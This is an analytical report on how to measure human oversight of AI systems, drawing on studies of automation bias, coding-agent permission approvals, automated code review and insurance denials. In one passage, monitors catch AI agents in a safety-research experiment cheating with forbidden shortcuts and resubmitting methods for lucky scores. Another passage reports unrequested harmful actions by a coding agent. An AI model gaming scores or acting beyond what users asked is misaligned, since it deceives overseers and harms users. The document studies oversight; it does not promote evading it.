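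For TikTok, the analyst would first collect moderator postings by ByteDance and its known contractors, including advertisements that don't name the client. The search should cover languages as well as countries, because the DSA covers moderators who work on the EU service wherever they are. The count may therefore need to include a posting in London for a German-speaking moderator and exclude one in Lisbon for a Brazilian Portuguese speaker. The analyst would then apply the corrections for duplicates, evergreen advertisements and misclassified postings.

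The analyst then has to allow for the delay between a job posting and the new moderator starting work. If recruitment and training take three months, postings from October to March correspond to people who start work between January and June. TikTok has published only seven reports, which give six changes, and one of those coincides with the new template. With so few points, an analyst who tries several delays will find one that fits by luck. It is better to choose the delay using one platform and test it on the others.

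Turnover makes a larger difference. The table shows how many moderators TikTok must have hired to get from one published count to the next, assuming no layoffs and equal numbers of leavers in each half of the year.

| Annual turnover | Hires needed, July–December 2024 | Hires needed, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 431 |
| 30% | 406 | 615 |
| 40% | 724 | 799 |

For late 2024, almost any estimate between 90 and 720 hires would agree with the published count at some plausible rate of turnover, so a match in a single period is almost no evidence that the method works. Comparing the two periods is a much better test, because at all three turnover rates TikTok hired more moderators in early 2026 than in late 2024, even though it had far fewer of them. If the postings show the reverse, either the method is wrong or something other than ordinary turnover, such as layoffs, reduced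 the staff. If TikTok had dismissed 300 moderators in late 2024, for example, it would have needed 706 hires at 30% turnover, more than in early 2026. Before looking at the result, the analyst needs to estimate turnover from workers' profiles and search for layoff notices.

The method should also beat a simple forecast that the next count will equal the last one. That forecast would have been wrong by 547 moderators in late 2024 but by only 64 in early 2026, so the posting method needs to be more accurate in periods when staffing changes quickly. Repeating the test with ByteDance's postings for sales jobs would be another useful control. If those predict the number of moderators equally well, the method is measuring the company's general hiring.

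Separate estimates for each language would add many data points. They would also help catch errors that cancel out in the total, such as missing both a cut in German moderation and an equal increase in staff with no assigned language. The estimates would not be independent, though, because a multilingual moderator appears in several counts.

### Interpreting the result

Good agreement across several platforms and languages would show that corrected postings can track the number of people in a dedicated oversight role. That would justify using postings to estimate moderator numbers at smaller platforms, which don't have to publish them, and at larger platforms in the periods between reports. It would be weaker evidence that postings can track embedded oversight, such as the checking that programmers and recruiters do, because moderators are among the easiest reviewers to find in postings.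 Employers hire them in large numbers and often ask for a particular language.

If the method failed even for content moderators, estimates for less visible kinds of oversight would deserve little trust until the cause was found. The pattern of errors would help identify it. If postings fall while the published count holds steady, this suggests that work has moved to contractors the search missed, or that the company is filling jobs by internal transfer. Since July 2025, analysts have been able to check this by comparing the platform's own postings with its count of internal moderators, and the contractors' postings with the external count. If the internal estimate is accurate and the external one is not, the search for contractors needs improvement, but the rest of the method may be sound.

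Steady postings alongside a falling number of moderators suggest layoffs or evergreen advertisements. An error that appears at several platforms only in the second half of 2025 probably comes from the new template. In that case, the analyst should test the periods before and after the template changed separately, even though the later series is still very short.

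## Checking whether remaining reviewers exercise judgement

Reviewers can keep their jobs and check as many items as before while checking each one less carefully. The ICLR conference may be an example, since papers there still receive about four reviews each but the reviews have become shorter. Gan also reports that reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and that most of the fall had happened by 2023.

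A short review can be right, and a less confident reviewer may be more honest, so neither trend proves that the reviews got worse. A better test is whether papers with higher review scores later attract more citations. Gan measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.55 in 2019–2023 to 0.38 in 2024–2025 for papers based on proofs, and from 0.56 to 0.37 for papers based on benchmark tests. But the newest papers have had little time to collect citations, which could lower the correlation even if reviewers judged as well as before.

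### Automation bias

People who check an AI system's work can become less careful because the system is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and others, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

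The bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A moderator who only looks at videos that a system has flagged will make many errors of omission, which won't appear in a record of the moderator's decisions.

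Errors of commission are easier to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives more detail on the mammogram experiment that the EDPS describes. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helps a good deal, which is a reason to track the seniority of reviewers, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The figures may not apply in hospitals, where a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

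The effort of correcting an error also affects whether reviewers accept it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the US checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the errors they found were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

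The participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with sceptics catching more errors. Two teams with the same headcount, pay and qualifications could therefore provide different amounts of oversight. However, the participants were online workers doing a short task, and professionals who face consequences for mistakes may behave differently.

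Susceptibility to incorrect advice also varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the general public followed such advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The gap may be due to the cadets' training or to how the academy selects its students.

Having the AI explain its recommendations, or using a more accurate AI, does not reliably keep reviewers exercising their own judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's research on "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

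### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna approved automated decisions almost instantly, according to internal records from 2022 that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Over two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PXDX, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system is a simple algorithm that compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and procedures and flags any mismatch. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

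Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 80 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Labour data would not have shown this. Cigna employed qualified doctors with the title of medical director, and one who signed PXDX denials had held the job for over 30 years. The evidence came from monthly scorecards that Cigna sent its doctors, showing how many PXDX cases each had handled.

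Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and described PXDX as a way to speed up payment. Patients have sued, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

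### Approving a coding agent's actions

More recent figures come from coding agents. Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, so the rejection rate has dropped from 7% to 3%.

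The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that they scrutinise plans but often approve commands by reflex. This is plausible, although users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as preferring a different approach.

Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people reject dangerous permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the human one, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0%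 to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when users let it run. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than developers with their own files at stake. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the people or auto mode would have blocked.

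### Why a high approval rate proves nothing on its own

A reviewer who approves 97% of an AI system's decisions may be careless, or the system may be right 97% of the time. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Very different values can give the same result:

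| Per 1,000 decisions | Careful reviewer, accurate AI | Careless reviewer, inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 30 | 6 |
| Correct decisions rejected | 0 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong decisions approved | 0 | 194 |

The second reviewer rejects 3% of decisions at random, which is worth nothing as oversight.

A high rate of overruling the AI isn't necessarily good either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians who had the model evidently gained little from it, perhaps because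 they ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. If they ignored good advice, overruling the model more often would have made their results worse.

Approval rates are more useful when reviewers judge comparable cases. Suppose a company randomly assigns cases from one queue to two reviewers, and one rejects 8% while the other rejects 0.5%. With enough cases, differences in the AI's output can't explain the gap, so at least one reviewer is applying the wrong standard.

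The most direct way to measure d is to plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate of d will be too high. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that may fail and whose effectiveness needs direct evaluation.

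### Measures that labour data need beside them

Chan and colleagues propose four metrics that would supply much of the missing information. They designed the metrics for AI companies' own research, but other organisations could adapt them.

Time-tracking software would record what researchers do on their screens and sort it into activities, including reviewing AI outputs. Dividing review time by the number of outputs reviewed gives the average time per output. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, with employees' privacy as a main obstacle. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it can't measure how hard someone is concentrating.

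Time per case is better at ruling out careful review than at confirming it. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on a case may have spent four of them on something else. Averages can also mislead. A reviewer who approves 90% of cases in two seconds each and spends three minutes on each of the rest averages about 20 seconds. That may be a sensible use of time if the quick cases are routine, but the average doesn't show the split, so the analyst should ask for the whole distribution.

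Whenever a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run, the people involved would complete a short survey. They would state whether AI proposed the options, whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and what oversight they exercised. Companies could add the survey to their existing approval process, but Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as only low to moderate, because each company would first have to define which decisions count and how to assess the AI's part in them. The answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Companies would also be reluctant to publish the results, which could reveal their strategy.

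**Defects.** For a random sample of AI outputs, the company would record what kind of human review each received, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. Of the four measures, this comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. It is also among the hardest to collect, and its feasibility is again low to moderate. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in code, but not on what counts as a flaw in a scientific paper. Many outputs are also partly human work.

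Comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed outputs can give the wrong answer, because companies tend to review the riskiest work most closely. Suppose 10% of the reviewed outputs later turn out to have defects, compared with 4% of the unreviewed ones. The review may still have been effective if 30% of the reviewed outputs had defects before review. Choosing at random which outputs get a thorough review would solve this problem, at least for work where an unreviewed mistake does little harm.

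Counts of errors found later are also too low, because they miss errors that nobody looked for. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, according to ProPublica. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the lawsuit against the company alleges about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. If both figures applied to the 300,000 denials, patients would have appealed 15,000 and won 12,000, only 4% of the total. Nobody would know how many of the 285,000 unappealed denials were wrong. The 80% rate can't simply be applied to them, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

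**Permissions.** A company would list what its AI systems may do, such as changing live software or starting a training run, and what human approval each action requires. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible because companies that use AI agents already have to decide what to allow and what needs approval. The list's main weakness is that practice can differ from policy, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A longer list of unsupervised actions may also be reasonable if the AI has become more reliable.

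Claude Code's permission requests were meant to let a person decide whether each command should run, but by the summer of 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. A dated permission list would record that change.

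None of the four metrics fully covers a reviewer's authority to stop a decision. An analyst can ask who may stop a decision without a manager's consent, how long that takes, and how often the decision stays stopped. If reviewers object to 50 decisions in a month and the company reverses 45 of them, the objections succeed 90% of the time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists other useful questions for organisations that use language models in hiring, including how often people monitor the system, whether more than one person checks each case, and whether reviewers' disagreements lead to changes in the system.

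Some organisations' software logs already contain much of this information. Jobindex records which candidates its recruiters view, click on and contact, so it can distinguish a recruiter who assesses the AI's list from one who skips it. Kaya and Bogers analysed these logs for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters who assessed the AI's list and then searched for more candidates produced the most gender-balanced results, better than either the AI or recruiters working alone. Lists also tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of job. But the logs still provide evidence, unavailable from staff numbers, that recruiters' checking changed outcomes.

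### Fewer reviewers with better tools

A smaller staff can provide more oversight if its tools direct attention to the right cases. Suppose 100 reviewers check a random 40% of a company's AI outputs and catch half of the errors in them, or 20% of all errors. The company then dismisses 40 reviewers and buys a tool that scans every output and sends the most suspicious tenth to the remaining 60, who can spend 2.4 times as long on each one. If that tenth contains 80% of the errors and the reviewers catch three quarters of those, they catch 60% of all errors. Job postings and payrolls would show a 40% cut, although the reviewers would be catching three times as many errors.

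Anthropic's results are the closest real example, because the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The company also had a model grade user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work.

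Whether this counts as more human oversight depends on what people still do. They no longer judge each command, but someone has to decide what the tool should block and test whether it does. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic examples, then used the results to improve it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. A few experts doing this work may accomplish more than thousands of users clicking "approve". If nobody did it, the tool could start to miss a new kind of error without anyone noticing. The company in the example should therefore keep some reviewers to check a random sample of the outputs its tool marks as safe.

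Better tools can also give reviewers more work to check. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If someone has to review each change, the same number of reviewers would have a fifth less time for each one.

### Combining staff, workload and depth of review

In the table below, workload means the total number of AI outputs that need checking. The best measure of depth of review is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in the outputs they examine, and time per case is a weaker substitute. All three should cover the same period and include contractors.

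| Staff | Workload | Depth of review | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | There is no sign of a loss, unless real errors have become more harmful or harder to spot than the planted ones. |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Reviewers are exercising less judgement, and labour data alone would miss it. |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | Each check is as good as before, but reviewers are checking a smaller share of outputs unless they have become faster. |
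| Rises | Rises faster | Falls | Oversight is falling behind even though employment is growing. |
| Falls | Falls equally | Steady | Oversight has probably kept pace with a smaller need for it. |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Steady | Oversight has probably fallen, unless better tools let each reviewer cover more. |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Falls | Human oversight has very probably declined, whatever caused the job cuts. |
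| Falls | Steady or rises | Rises | Fewer reviewers may be achieving more. Errors planted across all outputs, including those nobody opens, would confirm it. |
| Any | Any | Unknown | The data support a conclusion about oversight capacity, but not about how much oversight people achieve. |

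## Which oversight functions are most exposed to automation

Machines will take over some kinds of checking much sooner than others. Five questions help to predict which:

1. Can AI do the check about as well as the people who do it now?
2. Can anyone find out cheaply and quickly whether a check was right?
3. How many outputs need a check?
4. What does a missed error cost, and who pays for it?
5. Does a law, licence or contract require a person?

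The second question matters because developers can train a model for a task much more easily if they can score its answers, and because an employer needs some way to notice when an automated check stops working.

The third and fourth questions decide whether automation pays. An employer saves money if:

n × (c − x × L) > F

Here n is the number of outputs, c the saving on each check, x the share of outputs where the machine misses an error that a person would have caught, L the employer's loss from each such error, and F the cost of building the automated check. Suppose automation saves $2 per check, the machine misses one more error per 1,000 outputs than a person would, and each missed error costs the employer $500. The net saving is $1.50 per output, so the system recovers a building cost of $300,000 after 200,000 outputs. If each missed error cost the employer $5,000, automation would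 never pay for itself. But if a customer bears that $5,000 loss and never finds out, the employer saves the full $2 per check.

Gan includes the fifth question in a model of how much labour a job needs:

human labour per output = e × s + (1 − e) × r

In Gan's model, e is the share of a job that is execution, s is the human labour that each unit of execution still needs, and r is the share of evaluation labour that stays human however capable AI becomes. Gan assumes r is above zero because people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. In a job that consists only of checking, e is 0, so the labour per output cannot fall below r.

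Gan does not estimate r and treats it as the same in every occupation, but accepts that licensing and liability could make it vary. It probably varies a great deal for oversight jobs. Also, r measures labour, not the number of approvals. If a rule requires a person to approve every decision, but each approval takes a hundredth of the time it used to, r is only 0.01.

### Capability and actual replacement

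Employers do not always carry out their plans to replace staff with AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled its second wave of layoffs because its AI agents underdelivered. An analyst who relied on the plan would have recorded job losses that did not happen.

Replacement can also happen without dismissals. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample probably leaves out companies that tried AI and gave up on it.

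An employer can also automate a check before AI is good enough to do it. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some Meta staff say this is happening in content moderation, though Meta disagrees.

Epoch AI's scale for AI research tasks helps distinguish whether AI can do a task from whether it has replaced people. At level 4 a person still approves the result, while at level 5 AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Most of the remaining oversight disappears between those two levels, so a benchmark score showing that AI can do the work is not evidence that people have stopped approving it.

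### Rating and labelling training data

AI companies have been automating this work for years. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a training method in which a model, instead of a person, picks the less harmful of two answers. Language models now do much of the grading in research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured faults such as deception without human raters, using fixed rules in some tests and a language model to grade the answers in others.

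Human decisions can also become training data for the system that replaces the people who made them. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise.

Labels are much harder to automate when only experts can provide them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relied on experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% among the revised preferences they held with strong confidence. There was no correct answer to look up, so the experts' agreement was the only standard available. A model could learn to imitate the preferences they agreed on, but nobody could use an easier test to confirm that the model was right.

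Generalist raters are therefore much more exposed than specialists. Cuts at GlobalLogic and Scale AI and the high pay of specialists are consistent with this, but the evidence covers only a few companies. Labour data also track this work poorly because so much of it takes place on gig platforms. Even employees who do it can be hard to count. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Meta assigned engineers to data labelling before its layoffs. A payroll sorted by occupation would probably still list them as engineers.

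### Code review and approval of agents' actions

The evidence of both capability and replacement is strongest for software. Tests can catch many errors within minutes, companies can undo most bad changes, and the volume of changes is growing very fast. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a fixed group of reviewers could just manage to read every change in May, they could have read about 8% of September's changes, assuming the changes were of similar size.

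The Claude Code team, which keeps its code in a separate repository, has automated most of the reading in code review. Claude first tests each change, and a second agent reviews it. Once the author submits the change, more agents search it for bugs and vote on whether each finding is real, while another automated review looks for security problems. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

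The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. This removes the independent colleague that traditional code review depends on. An author who has misunderstood the problem may well approve a solution based on the same misunderstanding.

From June to September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that automated review did not cause a collapse in quality. However, if the number of accepted changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share also excludes errors that nobody has noticed, and other improvements during those months may have helped lower it.

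Wang points out that code review is also meant to help colleagues understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. Chan and colleagues warn about this loss of detailed knowledge. A low rate of reverted changes would not reveal the loss until the automated checks failed and people had to step in.

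Anthropic's staffing figures show how little of this would appear in payroll data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research division, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

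But *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026) notes that Anthropic also tripled in size in a year. If technical staff tripled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors doubled (3 × 14 ÷ 21 = 2), and an analyst who counted junior engineers would see strong growth.

People have not kept up with what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). If that figure also applies to non-technical staff, they read less than half of the output, even if they spend all of that time reading.

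These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. Bot Mutiny cites researchers who told *The Guardian* that they doubted the motives behind the report and its framing, since the company was about to go public. The data on unread output are more credible than the productivity claims in one respect, because they do not make the product look good.

Employers may value judgement more even as people do less routine review. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more people with long experience because intuition is now more valuable. Employers could therefore ask for more judgement in job postings while each engineer examines a smaller share of the code.

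Approving an agent's individual commands is even more exposed than code review, since Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Labour data would not show a decline in human approval, because hardly anyone has a job that consists of approving commands.

### Privacy and product risk review

Meta used to have people review almost every new feature for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and no product could launch until a risk assessor approved it. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review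 is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team asks for it.

This work seems poorly suited to automation, because a privacy problem may take months to emerge and can be hard to trace to one decision. But much of the harm falls on users, while a slow review delays the company's launch. The change at Meta therefore suggests that the fourth question can outweigh the second.

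Meta told NPR that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits them. But the documents show that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products.

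Automating 90% of reviews would remove less than 90% of the work if the hardest cases stay with people. Suppose a routine review takes one hour and a complex one takes five. A batch of 100 reviews, ten of them complex, would take people 140 hours. Automating the 90 routine ones would leave 50 hours of work, a drop of 64%. Automation seems to have reduced staffing at Meta. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation and had told staff that automation reduced the need for them.

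Labour data should show this kind of decline fairly well, because many risk reviewers have dedicated roles with recognisable titles. Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, so if automation caused the job losses, risk review jobs should have held up better in Ireland than in the United States. The teams may be too small for job postings to show this difference clearly, so workers' profiles would be a better source.

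### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A remote assistant's workload depends on how often the car requests help, which happens when the car is stuck or its software has low confidence in how to proceed. Better driving software therefore reduces the workload even if no one automates the assistant's job directly.

Waymo's figures for February 2026 can be used to roughly estimate how much human attention is available to its cars. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock, the company has 11,760 hours of assistance a week. Its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so each assistant-hour covers about 34 rides and 340 miles of driving. These figures give an upper limit on the attention each ride receives, since the assistants may spend much of their time waiting.

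If each remote assistant works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs at least 294 to keep 70 on duty around the clock, and more to cover holidays and illness. An analyst who compared those 294 employees with Waymo's 3,000 cars would find about one assistant for every ten cars, but only one for every 43 cars is on duty. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, so US employment data would leave out about 147 of the 294.

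Growth in the fleet can hide a fall in human involvement per car. Suppose Waymo triples its fleet while each car requests help half as often. It would need 105 assistants on duty instead of 70, so employment would rise by 50% even though each car received half as much help. Less help per car would be welcome if the cars drove better, but not if they had just become less likely to request help when they needed it.

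The Markey office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, so the law does little to protect these jobs. The companies have a practical reason to keep them, because a car that cannot reach an assistant may pull over and stop. The number of assistants per car will probably fall, but outsiders cannot tell how quickly because they have only one staffing figure and no data on requests for assistance.

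### Reading medical images

In breast screening, AI has already replaced some human readings without replacing the radiologist. *MASAI*, a Swedish trial (Lång et al., 2023), randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

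Radiologists in the trial made 44% fewer readings with AI than without it (46,345 compared with 83,231) and found more cancers (244 compared with 203). The second reader is therefore much more exposed to automation than the first. However, a single radiologist who has seen the AI's score is less independent than two who read separately, and the trial's detection figures do not capture this loss of independence.

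An error in reading a scan can kill a patient, and doctors may not discover a missed cancer for years. Licensing and liability also give hospitals reasons to keep a radiologist involved, so complete replacement is unlikely in the near future, even where AI reads images well. Employment data would be a poor guide to partial replacement, because radiologists have other work and many health systems do not have enough of them. For example, a hospital could halve the number of radiologists who read each scan and still want to hire more.

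### Credit, benefit and insurance decisions

Organisations can automate much of this work without advanced AI. Cigna's PXDX system, for example, is a simple algorithm. The work involves many decisions, and a wrongly rejected applicant usually bears most of the harm.

A lender learns which borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If it refuses 1,000 applicants and 600 of them would have repaid, its records show none of those 600 errors. Benefit offices and insurers have a similar problem, because they learn about wrongful denials mainly from people who appeal. An automated system could therefore appear accurate while rejecting many people who qualify.

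The law protects human involvement more strongly here than in most other functions, so employers may keep the reviewers but leave them little to decide. Job titles such as loan officer or medical director would not change, nor would the number of staff. Labour data are therefore least able to detect a loss of oversight in the functions where reviewers are most likely to approve decisions without scrutiny.

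### AI safety research

AI safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour in AI models and develop ways to prevent it. Some of this work is mostly execution, such as running experiments to fix a known fault, and some is evaluation, such as deciding which projects deserve attention and whether their results are trustworthy. AI has become very good at execution, but the evidence on its ability to evaluate is mixed.

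Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried to improve on it. The best methods reduced every fault, including on tests that the agents had never seen.

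Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Not counting the computing power for training, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

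Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that they did not need human direction for this kind of problem.

Every fault in the experiment had a score that showed whether a method worked. People chose these tests, but machines did much of the checking during the experiment. One model checked the code for each method for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. Monitoring found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher because the monitoring may have missed some cheating.

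Judging research proposals is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice in 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

The model did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. That might be fairly easy to correct, so the gap may not last. The human figure is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary set of proposals, because the test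 includes only pairs on which the experts had a clear preference.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also finds a weakness in AI models' judgement. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

But AI does well at some kinds of research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which AI sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Experiments eventually showed which predictions were right, so the result is compatible with *TASTE* if the obstacle is the lack of a reliable score rather than judgement itself.

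That lack of a score also makes mistakes harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents detect, leaving a company falsely confident that its next model is safe. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often this would happen. The five questions can obscure the risk that a company automates this judgement too early because nothing immediately goes wrong.

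Outsiders can count safety researchers from public profiles, but job titles rarely show who runs experiments and who judges the results. A company could halve its safety staff and keep all the senior people who decide what to trust, or keep everyone and let AI agents make more of those decisions.

### Laws that require a person

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

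The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, though that entry does not mention claims. AI in medical devices counts as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Code review, data labelling and the review of a company's own products are not on the list.

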